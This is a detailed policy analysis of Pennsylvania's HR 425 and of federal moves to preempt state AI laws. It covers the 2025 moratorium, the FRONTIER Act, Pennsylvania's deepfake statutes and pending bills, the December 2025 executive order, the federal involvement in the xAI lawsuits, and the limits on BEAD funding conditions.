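The sponsors and their critics disagreed about how many state laws the draft would preempt. Trahan's office named frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, along with a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data and part of another California law on labeling AI content, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the current floor into "a federal ceiling".

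*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) is a more useful criticism because Bullock, a legal researcher who works on AI safety, likes the rest of the draft. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed but argued that its preemption made it harmful as written. No existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so nobody can be sure how courts would apply it. Bullock expected judges to look at what a state law does as well as how its drafters labeled it. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban worked as an order to slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could regulate.

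The same reasoning could defeat an attempt to save the hiring law. The state might drop its order to developers and instead forbid employers to use software not tested for bias before its release. Although this would be written as a rule about use, an employer could comply only if the developer had run the test, so a court might well treat it as a rule about development.

Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly void part of a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material or illegal deepfakes. It might also void state laws on children's chatbots if companies could comply only by changing how they train their models. The 2025 House ban would have spared any such law that carried a criminal penalty. The June draft has no such exemption, so it could reach further than the earlier ban in this respect.

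Bullock was more concerned about the laws that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029. HR 425's sponsors shared this concern. Three years is a short time for most laws, but AI models may change a great deal in that time.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the preemption considerably before introducing a formal bill. Their House bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers handle those risks, and incident reporting. States could still regulate the use of AI, protect minors from AI and set rules for their own agencies. The bill would leave the state hiring law fully intact, because its definition of catastrophic risk does not cover bias in hiring.

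The bill's federal provisions are also stronger, setting fairly demanding rules in the areas where states would lose power. The secretary of commerce could suspend work on a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and a company that defied the order would face fines of up to $10 million a day.

The wording still leaves room for dispute. A state could argue that duties already in its law are not "new". The sponsors evidently disagree, because the *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists existing laws in California, New York and Illinois as examples of what the clause targets. The part on incident reporting is also broader than its heading, since it covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" without limiting them to frontier models or catastrophic risks. The bill might therefore block a state requirement that chatbot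 companies report when their safety filters fail adult users.

The bill would take much less power from the states than the June draft, but it would do so permanently because its preemption section has no expiry date. It would set a federal ceiling over a small part of AI law. According to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the aim is a "uniform national standard" that prevents a patchwork of state rules on catastrophic risk.

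### What "blanket moratorium" would reach

HR 425 must apply to the 2025 House ban, since the sponsors cite that bill as a reason for the resolution. The House ban exempted criminal laws and probably general ones, so the word "blanket" in clause 2 of HR 425 must allow for some exceptions, or the clause would not cover the sponsors' main example. It is hard to say how many exceptions the word allows.

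It is less clear whether the resolution covers the Senate's broadband version. Clause 2 is about legislation that "imposes" a moratorium, and a state could have avoided this one by refusing the money. Clause 3 objects to withholding broadband funds, but it is addressed to the president and the Justice Department, not Congress. On a strict reading, neither clause covers a funding condition written by Congress. The sponsors would surely have opposed it anyway, and the opening clause refers to "any and all efforts", which is broad enough to include it.

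The 2026 proposals are further from the resolution's wording. The White House blueprint could displace many state laws, but clause 2 probably does not cover it, because the blueprint would put a national standard in their place and has several large exceptions. The June draft is a moratorium because it expires, but it hardly seems a blanket one, since states could still regulate every use of AI. The best argument for applying clause 2 to the draft is that most AI developers would have faced neither state nor federal rules on development for three years.

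The FRONTIER Act is neither temporary nor broad. A Pennsylvania legislator could reasonably oppose it because it takes away the state's power over frontier models, but would have to rely on clause 4 rather than the objection to a moratorium.

### After the midterm elections

No federal moratorium on state AI laws was in force in early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act had gone to two House committees on July 23, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by September. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

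Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in the November midterm elections. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith et al., 2026) predicted that the results would not end the patchwork of state laws but could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight. Another ten-year ban like the one proposed in 2025 is now very unlikely to pass. The 2025 ban passed a Republican-controlled House by a single vote, and then almost every senator voted against it.

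Democrats will not be able to write the rules alone, however, because Trump can veto a bill and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argued that the threat of a veto favors light regulation. The threat also makes a strong federal floor difficult to enact, because the White House wants to displace burdensome state laws and a floor would leave them all in force. Any deal between the two parties will probably include some preemption. The FRONTIER Act, which has three sponsors from each party, shows how limited that preemption might be.

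## Which Pennsylvania laws were at stake

HR 425 says that Pennsylvania had already "enacted and enforced" laws on deepfakes, manipulated intimate material and AI-generated child sexual abuse material, but does not name them. Act 125 of 2024 and Act 35 of 2025 together cover all three subjects. Both are criminal laws aimed at people who misuse AI, and the ten-year ban that the US House passed in May 2025 would have left them in force. The ban was a much greater threat to pending state bills, most of which would have put civil duties on companies.

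### Act 125 and sexual images

*Act 125* (Pennsylvania General Assembly, 2024) extends three existing crimes to cover artificial images. Governor Josh Shapiro signed it on October 29, 2024, and it took effect two months later.

One of these crimes is sharing an intimate image to harass someone. It used to cover only images of a current or former partner. It now also covers a realistic artificial image of anyone naked or engaged in sexual conduct, if the person who shares it intends to "harass, annoy or alarm" somebody. The crime is a second-degree misdemeanor, punishable by up to two years in prison, or a first-degree misdemeanor, punishable by up to five, if the image shows a minor. Because the law requires this intent, someone who makes a fake nude image of an adult and sells it without meaning to upset anyone does not commit this crime.

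The rules on child sexual abuse material are stricter. Distributing, possessing or deliberately viewing a realistic artificial image of a child in a sexual act is a crime even if the person did not mean to harass anyone. The existing criminal penalties for such material apply, according to the law firm Orrick.

The remaining crime concerns minors who send sexually explicit images of minors. Penalties range from a summary offense, Pennsylvania's lowest category, to a second-degree misdemeanor, according to the General Assembly's fiscal note on the bill.

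Act 125 mostly applies to people who use AI tools, not the companies that make them. It does protect AI developers from prosecution if they discover artificial child sexual abuse material and promptly report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. The act applies to images that depend substantially on "technical means, including artificial intelligence or photo editing software", so a fake made by hand in an editing program counts the same as one from an AI image generator.

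The state had enforced this law, as the sponsors said. Attorney General Sunday filed the first charges involving AI in a sexual abuse case in April 2025, according to Keystone Newsroom's *Creating deepfakes with malicious intent will soon be a crime in Pennsylvania*. Sunday's office has since charged several people with felonies under Act 125, according to *Deep Fake Images and Sextortion*, a guide from the state's Office of School Climate and Well-Being.

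### Act 35 and digital forgery

The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Act 35* (2025) created a crime called digital forgery. A person commits it by making a fake but convincing image, video or voice recording of a real person without that person's consent, and distributing it as genuine. The prosecution must also show that the defendant intended to defraud or injure someone, or knowingly helped somebody else to do so. Governor Shapiro signed the act on July 7, 2025, six days after the US Senate voted to remove the ten-year ban on state AI laws from the budget bill.

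Digital forgery is normally a first-degree misdemeanor. Crowell & Moring's *Forged Faces, Real Liability* gives the fine as $1,500 to $10,000. The offense becomes a third-degree felony, with up to seven years in prison, if it is part of a scheme to defraud or coerce someone or to steal money or property. The Pennsylvania Governor's Office's *Governor Shapiro Signs New Digital Forgery Law* gives the example of a scammer who fakes a grandchild's voice to get money from an older relative. The announcement also says the felony covers fakes that "cause injury", which is too broad, because under the statute a fake meant only to humiliate someone would be a misdemeanor.

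Act 35 exempts the developers and providers of the technology, so a company that sells voice-cloning software is not guilty of digital forgery when a customer uses it for a scam. The act also exempts constitutionally protected activity, and defendants can avoid conviction by showing that they took reasonable steps to warn viewers or listeners that the material was fake.

### The main bills of the 2025–2026 session

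The legislature considered many other AI measures. LegiList's *Artificial Intelligence Bills* listed 19 in April 2026, including HR 425. Five bills received much of the attention, and each passed at least one committee. None of the five appears to have become law before the session ended on November 30, when unfinished bills lapsed.

House Bill 95, from HR 425 co-sponsor Christopher Pielli, would require businesses to disclose AI-generated imagery in advertising. Media companies that unknowingly publish an unlabeled ad would not face penalties, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Pa. House passes bill requiring disclosure of AI imagery in ads* (2026). Consumers could sue under the state's Unfair Trade Practices and Consumer Protection Law, a main reason the PA Chamber opposed the bill. The House passed it 124 to 78 on June 17, 2026. It went to the Senate's technology committee five days later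 and was still there in July, according to LegiScan's *PA HB95*.

House Bill 2314, sponsored by Ciresi and Ortitay, would require the attorney general's office to start a public education campaign about AI within a year and then report to the legislature on how well it worked. The House voted 198 to 3 on June 3 to send the bill to the Senate, according to Pennsylvania House Democrats' *House greenlights AI safety education effort*. In the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *AG Sunday Reacts to Pa. Senate, House Actions on Legislation* (2026), Sunday welcomed the money the bill would bring.

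House Bill 1925 would regulate the use of AI in health care by hospitals and other health facilities, private insurers, and the plans that manage care for Medical Assistance (Pennsylvania's Medicaid program) and the Children's Health Insurance Program. They would have to disclose their use of AI in major decisions, review the AI for safety, and have a qualified person consider each patient's circumstances. For insurers, major decisions include prior authorization, which means deciding whether to cover a treatment before the patient receives it.

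The bill responded partly to class-action lawsuits accusing large insurers of using AI to deny claims after spending seconds on each. The plaintiffs allege that as many as 90% of some denials were wrong, according to Pennsylvania House Democrats' *House Communications & Technology Committee holds hearing on bill to establish guardrails*, though the insurers' actual error rates could be much lower.

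The House passed HB 1925 by 144 votes to 59 on September 30, the same day it adopted HR 425. More than 40 Republicans must have voted for it, since Democrats held only a narrow majority. The bill reached a Senate committee on October 14, according to LegiScan's *PA HB1925*, and was still there in early November.

House Bill 2006, from Democratic Representative Melissa Shusterman, would regulate AI companions, which are chatbots that people use for friendship or romance. Pennsylvania House Democrats announced in June that a committee had approved the bill, in *Shusterman's AI chatbot safety bill reported out of committee*. Companies would have to detect and respond to signs of suicidal thinking, self-harm or violent intentions, and tell users that they are not talking to a human. They would also have to check users' ages and get parental consent for minors, according to a committee summary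 from House Democrats.

On September 28, the House passed a chatbot bill with fines of up to $100,000 per day for each violation. This was probably HB 2006, because Ortitay complained that the September bill would make companies collect more information about everyone, which fits HB 2006's age checks. The bill still needed the Senate's approval.

The Senate already had its own chatbot bill, Senate Bill 1090, sponsored by Pennycuick and Miller. It would require companion chatbots to disclose that they are not human and to have safeguards against suicide and self-harm (City & State Pennsylvania, 2026). *Pa. Senate passes bill regulating AI chatbots used by children and teens* (Karbal, 2026) reports that some of the bill's protections would apply only if the operator knows or suspects that a user is a minor. The attorney general could fine companies $10,000 per violation (WESA, 2026).

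The Senate passed SB 1090 by 49 votes to 1 on March 17, 2026. It went to Ciresi's House committee the next day and had not moved by late April, according to BillSponsor's *Pennsylvania Senate Bill 1090* (2025).

### Testing the measures against the 2025 ban

The table applies the text that the US House passed, as the Transparency Coalition reproduced it, and assumes each bill had become law. It treats general laws as exempt, following Obernolte's reading.

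The measures at stake also include two that HR 425's sponsors did not mention. House Bill 811 would set civil penalties for campaign ads that use AI to impersonate a candidate, according to Pennsylvania House Democrats. Philadelphia has an ordinance against using AI systems to set rents. US Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, listed it among the laws the moratorium would block. In *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, she argued that such systems let landlords collude to raise rents.

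| Measure | Does it regulate AI as such? | Would it have stayed enforceable? |
|---|---|---|
| Act 125: sexual images | No; it punishes people who share or possess certain images | Yes, because its penalties are criminal |
| Act 35: digital forgery | No; it punishes deception with computer-generated likenesses | Yes, because its penalties are criminal |
| Philadelphia's rent ordinance | Yes | Probably not |
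| HB 95: labels on ads | Disputed; it regulates ads made with AI | Probably not, though private lawsuits might have continued |
| HB 811: election deepfakes | Disputed; it regulates campaign ads made with AI | Probably not |
| HB 2314: public education | No | Yes |
| HB 1925: health care and insurance | Yes | No, except perhaps for publicly funded plans |
| HB 2006: AI companions | Yes | No |
| SB 1090: AI companions | Yes | No |

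### The criminal laws

Acts 125 and 35 are the easiest cases to judge because the ban exempted criminal penalties. Cantwell, who opposed the ban, agreed that states could still have enforced criminal penalties for spreading AI deepfakes.

As a backup, Pennsylvania could have made a good argument that Acts 125 and 35 are general laws that do not single out AI. Act 125 treats AI and photo editing software alike, and Act 35 applies to any "computer-generated" likeness. But the state could not easily have argued that Act 125 has nothing to do with AI, because the act defines AI in almost the same words as the federal law the ban relied on.

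The backup argument would have mattered under other versions of the ban. The House committee's version of May 14, 2025, lacked the criminal exemption, which Republicans added later, before the floor vote on May 22. Sunday therefore had good reason to worry about Act 125 when signing the attorneys general's letter on May 16, about a month after first using the law in an AI case.

According to *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (Haykel, 2025), written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Senate Commerce Committee removed the criminal exemption from the June version, which tied the ban to broadband money. Cantwell's summary covers both the House and Senate versions but does not mention this difference. If Haykel was right, Pennsylvania might have had to defend its deepfake prosecutions in court or give up broadband funds.

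### Where lawyers could disagree

It is unclear whether a law about AI-generated content, such as HB 95, regulates AI. Under HB 95, an advertiser could make an image with any AI model, and the model's developer would not have to change anything. The state could therefore argue that the bill regulates ads, not AI systems. Haykel considered the same argument about a Wisconsin law requiring labels on AI-generated political ads, and concluded only that the ban would "possibly" void it.

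The ban covered laws that restrict AI systems, and a rule that applies to an ad only because AI made it restricts how businesses use AI, so the argument seems weaker than it did at first. A court might still disagree, particularly if the law also covered synthetic images made without AI.

It was unclear whether the moratorium covered private lawsuits, so consumers might have been able to enforce HB 95 even if the state could not. The right to sue could then have become the bill's most important provision.

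HB 811 raises the same dispute over content, but the moratorium would have been more likely to block it than Act 35 because its penalties are civil. Cantwell listed similar civil laws in Washington, Montana and Arizona among those the ban would block. Pennsylvania prosecutors might still have used Act 35 against someone who faked a candidate's voice to injure the candidate, but they would have had to prove intent and overcome the exemption for constitutionally protected speech.

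HB 1925 is a clearer case because an AI tool that recommends whether an insurer should approve a treatment fits the ban's definition of an automated decision system almost perfectly. Haykel thought the ban would likely void an Illinois law that restricts AI in employment and requires employers to tell workers about it. HB 1925 would place similar restrictions and disclosure requirements on insurers' use of AI.

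The part of HB 1925 on publicly funded health plans is harder to judge. The state pays private insurers to run many of these plans, so it could argue it was setting terms for its contractors. Haykel and Cantwell disagreed about a New Hampshire law that limits how state agencies use AI. Haykel thought the law would probably survive because it did not appear to regulate AI in interstate commerce. Cantwell listed it among the laws the ban would block, at least for AI that the state buys from companies. HB 1925 would probably be harder to defend than New Hampshire's law because private insurers run the software.

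Pennsylvania could also have rewritten HB 1925 to avoid mentioning AI. A law that required a qualified person to review every denial of care, whether software or a clerk made the first decision, could well have counted as a general law. Patients would have kept the human review but lost the right to know that an insurer had used AI.

The ban would much more clearly have covered the two chatbot bills. Their safeguards against self-harm would require companies to change how an AI system behaves, and the ban mentioned "design" and "performance" requirements. The bills' fines would not have qualified them for the criminal exemption. Haykel thought the ban would likely void a Utah law requiring disclosures when consumers deal with generative AI, which creates text, images or other content. Both Pennsylvania bills include a similar requirement.

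HB 2314 would have been safe because it gives work to the attorney general's office and requires nothing of AI companies.

HB 1533 would have amended the state's crimes code to add liability for deploying an AI system. If the bill carried criminal penalties, the moratorium would have exempted it, even though it regulates AI more directly than a requirement to label ads does. This exemption could have encouraged states to prosecute companies for conduct they would otherwise have punished with a fine.

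### How much protection residents would have lost

The sponsors' list of existing laws is poor evidence that a moratorium would have left Pennsylvanians unprotected, because the House version would have spared every law on it. The Philadelphia ordinance was a better example of an existing protection at risk, and it would have supported clause 2 of HR 425, which defends local rules as well as state ones.

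Pennsylvania would also have lost less at first than several of its neighbors. Cantwell listed 17 states whose privacy laws let consumers opt out of profiling, the automated use of personal data to judge or predict things about them. The list includes Delaware, Maryland and New Jersey but not Pennsylvania.

Residents could still have used general laws against fraud, discrimination and unfair business practices if courts had accepted Obernolte's view of the ban. The class actions against insurers show that patients can at least bring claims without a law like HB 1925. But *House Passes 10-Year Federal Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (2025), by the law firm Goodwin, predicted that the exemption for general laws would cause disputes and probably litigation. Tech Policy Press' *The Big Beautiful Bill Could Decimate Legal Accountability for Tech* argued for reading the ban literally and predicted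 that it would destroy state laws far beyond AI. That prediction seems too pessimistic for ordinary fraud cases.

General laws also tend to help people after something has gone wrong. A family might sue a chatbot company after a child's suicide, but HB 2006 would have required the company to respond when the child first showed signs of suicidal thinking. Patients can challenge a denied claim, while HB 1925 would have put a qualified person in charge before the denial. Pennsylvania would have lost this kind of early protection under the ban, which supports the sponsors' other argument that the state "needs to be able to enact laws" against new threats.

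The sponsors could have used their own bills to make that argument. Pielli was the lead sponsor of HB 95 and Venkat of HB 1925. Waxman had introduced HB 1857, which would give consumers a right to human review of high-impact decisions. The ban would probably have blocked all three. It would have been less likely to block HB 2474, Nikki Rivera's bill with Republican Kristin Marcell, because that bill regulates schools and others who must report child abuse, requiring them to tell police immediately about suspected AI-generated sexual images of children. The House passed it unanimously in May 2026, according to Pennsylvania House Republicans' *Marcell, Rivera Bill Requiring Immediate Reporting of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2026).

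By the time the House adopted HR 425 in September 2026, these bills faced a smaller threat from Congress. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would let states regulate the use of AI and protect minors, so HB 95, HB 1925 and most provisions of the two chatbot bills would probably survive it. The sponsors' concern applies much more to a ban like the one proposed in 2025.

No federal moratorium was in force while the bills were pending in Harrisburg, and the state's divided legislature was the more immediate obstacle. An earlier version of HB 95 had died in the state Senate before Congress considered any ban, and SB 1090 spent at least its first month in the House in a committee whose chairman co-sponsored HR 425. But legislators can reintroduce a failed bill in the next session. A ten-year ban starting in 2025 would have covered four more full sessions of the General Assembly, and any civil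 AI rules that the two chambers agreed on would have been unenforceable until 2035.

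## Lawsuits and broadband money as pressure on states

While Congress argued over a moratorium, the Trump administration was already pressuring states by other means. In clause 3 of HR 425, the Pennsylvania House objects to the December 2025 executive order's threats of lawsuits and the loss of broadband money. Haddock introduced HR 425 six days before the Commerce Department was due to publish a list of objectionable state AI laws and set the terms on which states could lose money.

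### The December 2025 executive order

Trump makes three complaints about state AI laws in the order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He says that differing rules in 50 states make compliance harder, especially for start-ups, that some states require companies to "embed ideological bias" in AI models, and that some regulate conduct beyond their own borders. The only state law he names is Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which he says might force AI models to produce false results.

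The order gave the Justice Department 30 days to set up a group of lawyers, the AI Litigation Task Force, that would work only on contesting state AI laws. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. The list must include any law that requires AI models to "alter their truthful outputs", or that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. The task force can use this list but does not have to wait for it.

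Commerce also had 90 days to issue a notice making states with listed laws ineligible for BEAD "non-deployment funds", the money a state has left after paying for new internet connections. This restriction applies only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". Other agencies must review their discretionary grants, which give the agency some choice over who gets the money. The agencies could require a state to have no conflicting AI law, or to sign a binding agreement not to enforce one while it receives the grant.

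Two independent agencies also received tasks. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override state standards. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, must explain when its own statute overrides state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs.

Trump also asked two White House advisers to draft a proposal for Congress, which became the March 2026 blueprint. The proposal could not call for preempting state laws on child safety, on AI data centers and computing infrastructure, or on a state's own purchase and use of AI. These exemptions apply only to the proposal. *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025) points out that the task force could still sue over a child safety law, and Commerce could still list one. Some conservative commentators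 expected officials to leave such laws alone anyway, but Bullock was less sure, because states could rewrite many of the laws the White House most dislikes as child safety laws.

Part of Pennsylvania's SB 1090 aims to protect minors from companion chatbots. The White House could not have asked Congress to override those provisions, but the order would not have stopped the Justice Department from challenging them in court.

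Alan Butler, who leads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), called the order "exactly the opposite of what our country needs right now". He also wrote that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Butler is right about the law, but that does not answer Trump's complaint that 50 sets of rules are hard to follow. The order also doesn't claim to eliminate any state law.

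### Why an order cannot cancel a state law

Congress can preempt state law, but an executive order only instructs federal officials. Trump's order does not change a company's legal duties, so a company in Pittsburgh could not use it as a defense against a state fine.

The administration therefore needs help from others. It can ask a court to strike down a state law, act through an agency that Congress has given power over the subject, or attach conditions to federal money and hope that states give in. Each route has its own legal requirements.

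### What the government must prove in a lawsuit

To win in court, the Justice Department has to show that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with valid federal law. Showing that the law is expensive, unwise or contrary to the president's policy is not enough.

The order suggests arguing that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and courts have long inferred that states may not interfere too much with that commerce, even where Congress has not acted. Lawyers call this the dormant commerce clause.

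In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court made it harder to challenge state laws over their effects in other states. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, and almost all the affected farms were in other states. The Court upheld the law, largely because California treated its own farmers the same way. It also rejected the idea that a state law is almost automatically invalid if its main practical effects are outside the state. Trump's complaint about states regulating beyond their borders is therefore a weak legal argument, although it may be a good reason for Congress to act.

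Opponents of state AI laws prefer an older case, *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), in which the Court struck down an Arizona rule that cantaloupes grown in the state had to be packed there. Under *Pike*, a law that treats everyone equally can still fail if its burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued that some state AI safety bills would fail this test because they were unlikely to make anyone safer. Bullock replied that judges usually leave such policy decisions to legislatures, and that the Court in *Pike* distinguished the Arizona rule from safety laws.

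The federal government would probably lose a commerce clause case against a law like SB 1090, which would apply equally to chatbot companies in Philadelphia and San Francisco and has an obvious safety purpose. It would have a much better case if the law exempted Pennsylvania companies.

The order also suggests arguing that existing federal regulations preempt some state laws. To argue this, the government has to identify a specific regulation that conflicts with the state law. Few federal AI regulations exist, and Bullock noted that companies could have brought such cases themselves if the arguments were strong.

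### The dispute over Colorado's AI law

According to S&P Global Market Intelligence (2026), the Justice Department established the task force in a memo dated January 9, 2026, one day before the deadline. The department's first court action against a state AI law came on April 24, when it moved to join a lawsuit that Elon Musk's company xAI had filed against Colorado. PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* (2026) described this as the first time the federal government had directly joined such a case.

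Colorado's law, signed in May 2024, was due to take effect on June 30, 2026. It required developers and users of certain AI systems to take "reasonable care" to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. A lender, for example, might have had to check whether its software rejected women more often than men with similar finances.

The government claimed that Colorado had violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, which limits a state's power to treat people differently by race or sex. It did not rely on either of the arguments that the order specifically mentions. In its announcement, the Justice Department objected that companies would have to prevent even unintentional differences in outcomes between groups. The government argued in its complaint that companies could do so only by taking race and sex into account, and that the law therefore "compels AI developers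 and deployers to discriminate", as quoted in Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*. The department also objected that the law exempted some discrimination meant to promote diversity.

The objection to the diversity exemption looks stronger. The Supreme Court has been hostile to racial preferences since it struck down race-conscious college admissions in 2023, and Colorado had written the exemption into the law itself. The argument about compelled discrimination is harder to make because the law covered only "unlawful" differences in treatment or impact. A company can also test its software for bias without treating any applicant differently based on race.

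On May 14, three weeks after the government intervened and before any court had decided the question, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law based on giving people notice. EPIC complained that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements", Broadband Breakfast reported.

The lawsuit may have led Colorado to act sooner, but that is poor evidence that federal pressure works on states in general. Governor Polis, a Democrat, had long criticized the original law and had even supported broad federal preemption to get rid of it. A state whose leaders liked their AI law would have had more reason to fight.

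### The Minnesota case

Lawyers at Jenner & Block expected the Colorado intervention to encourage other challenges. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues wrote in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* that the intervention could mark a new effort to preempt state laws through litigation. Three months later, xAI sued Minnesota over a ban on "nudification" technology, which turns ordinary pictures of people into realistic nude images. Companies face penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI argued that the ban violates the First Amendment by restricting too much lawful speech.

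The Justice Department filed in support of xAI in August, according to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026). The federal judge still refused to block Minnesota's ban, finding "without hesitation" on September 4 that the balance of interests favored the state, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*.

Minnesota won on narrow grounds. The judge refused xAI's request mainly because the company had waited almost three months after the law passed to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI appealed, and a court could still find that the ban violates the First Amendment. The case suggests that the Justice Department was willing to oppose even state AI laws with very sympathetic aims.

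Pennsylvania's Act 125 has a similar aim but would be harder to attack in this way. It punishes people who share or possess certain fake sexual images, while Minnesota's ban applies to the technology that makes them.

The federal government does not appear to have challenged a Pennsylvania law or named one as onerous. Pennsylvania had little for it to challenge, since neither Act 125 nor Act 35 requires an AI model to alter a truthful answer. HB 1925, a bill to require disclosure of the use of AI in health care, would have been a more likely target if it had become law.

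### What agencies can do

Federal agencies can preempt state laws by regulation, but only where Congress has given them the authority. The main possible source of authority for the FCC's disclosure standard is the Communications Act, which lets the agency regulate telecommunications services. An AI model is not a telecommunications service, so the FCC would need a very loose reading of the act. Even Lawrence Spiwak, a strong supporter of preempting state AI laws, concluded that the FCC was "highly unlikely" to succeed.

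Recent Supreme Court decisions make it riskier for agencies to rely on creative readings of statutes. Judges no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute, and they expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic or political importance.

The FTC can rely on an existing statute, because Congress long ago banned deceptive business practices. The administration argues that a state law requiring an AI model to alter a truthful output forces the company to deceive its customers, which federal law forbids. On July 1, 2026, almost four months after the order's deadline, the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement based on this argument. Under the proposed text, a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Sequeira (2026) noted in *Trump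 administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had already repealed the law by then.

Anyone using this theory against a state would have to show that the state's law requires false or misleading outputs. Bullock found no such requirement in Colorado's original law. Even if there were one, a company might avoid deceiving customers by telling them how it had adjusted the output.

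EPIC told the agency that "the FTC does not have the authority to preempt state law". That is probably too broad, because a valid FTC regulation can override a state law that conflicts with it. But the proposal is a policy statement rather than a regulation, so it sets out how the agency reads its statute, and a court can disagree. Its main effect may be to give companies an argument when a state sues them.

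### The law on grant conditions

The federal government can often use funding conditions to get states to do things it cannot order them to do. The Supreme Court set out the main limits on such conditions in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987). Congress had directed the Transportation Department to withhold 5% of certain highway funds from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. South Dakota, which allowed 19-year-olds to buy weak beer, sued and lost.

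Under *Dole*, the spending must serve the general welfare, and Congress must state the condition clearly enough for states to know what they are accepting. The condition cannot require states to violate the Constitution, and it must relate to the purpose of the money. The drinking age condition was related to highway money because young people were driving home drunk from states where they could legally buy alcohol.

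The Court added in *Dole* that financial pressure could become strong enough to amount to compulsion. It first found such compulsion in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012). The Affordable Care Act had required states to expand Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes, or risk losing all their existing Medicaid money. That money was more than 10% of an average state's budget, while South Dakota had stood to lose less than half of 1% of its budget in *Dole*. Seven justices considered the Medicaid threat unconstitutional.

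In both cases Congress had written the condition. But Congress created BEAD in 2021 without mentioning AI laws, and the president ordered the condition four years later. The government therefore has to show first that Congress gave the Commerce Department power to add it. This is the states' best argument, since Congress set a formula for dividing the money and did not authorize the department to withhold it for unrelated reasons. If a court agreed, the department could not withhold any money under the condition, which applies only to the "maximum extent allowed by Federal law."

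### Applying the limits to BEAD

Even if Commerce has this power, the condition may not satisfy the requirement of clear notice. States learned their BEAD allocations in 2023, more than two years before the order, and "onerous" has no clear meaning until Commerce publishes its list. The government could reply that states had no firm claim to the leftover money, because it had withdrawn approval for their non-deployment plans in June 2025 and they could still turn down the new terms. But Congress did not leave the terms open, which weakens that reply.

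The link between the condition and the money is also thin, much thinner than the link between the drinking age and road safety. The order requires Commerce to explain how differing state AI laws threaten broadband projects and the growth of AI services that need fast connections. Arielle Roth heads the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that runs BEAD, and told Congress in June 2026 that AI and broadband have a "symbiotic relationship". They do depend on each other to some extent, but it is hard to see how a Pennsylvania rule on health insurers' software would stop anyone from laying cable in Potter County.

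The states' argument about coercion is weaker, at least for Pennsylvania. The state had about $450 million left over, less than 1% of its roughly $50 billion annual general fund budget. That share is much closer to South Dakota's highway money than to Medicaid funding.

States have won a similar case against the Transportation Department, which had required grant recipients to help enforce federal immigration law. In November 2025, a federal trial court in Rhode Island ruled that the department had exceeded its authority, acted arbitrarily and violated the Constitution's limits on spending conditions. Higher courts could overturn the ruling.

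A BEAD lawsuit would also be harder to win, because Congress exempted BEAD decisions from the general law that lets courts strike down arbitrary agency action. In lawsuits under the BEAD statute, judges can overturn NTIA's decisions only for corruption, fraud or misconduct. States would have to argue that these limits do not apply when an agency exceeds its powers, and courts accept that argument only in narrow circumstances. Bullock gave the states "at least a decent chance", which seems fair. Even if a state won, the case could take several years, and the delay could harm the state.

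### Pennsylvania's share

Pennsylvania's BEAD award was $1.16 billion. On April 29, 2026, the day the House committee approved HR 425, the Pennsylvania Broadband Development Authority (2026) announced a signed agreement with NTIA to spend $711,295,843 of it. The money will connect 129,356 homes, businesses and other locations, which the authority described as all those in the state still without high-speed internet.

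The order threatened about $450 million, or 39% of the award. It did not threaten the other $711 million, because that money is for building connections. Pennsylvania would lose the $450 million under the order only if Commerce put one of the state's AI laws on its list.

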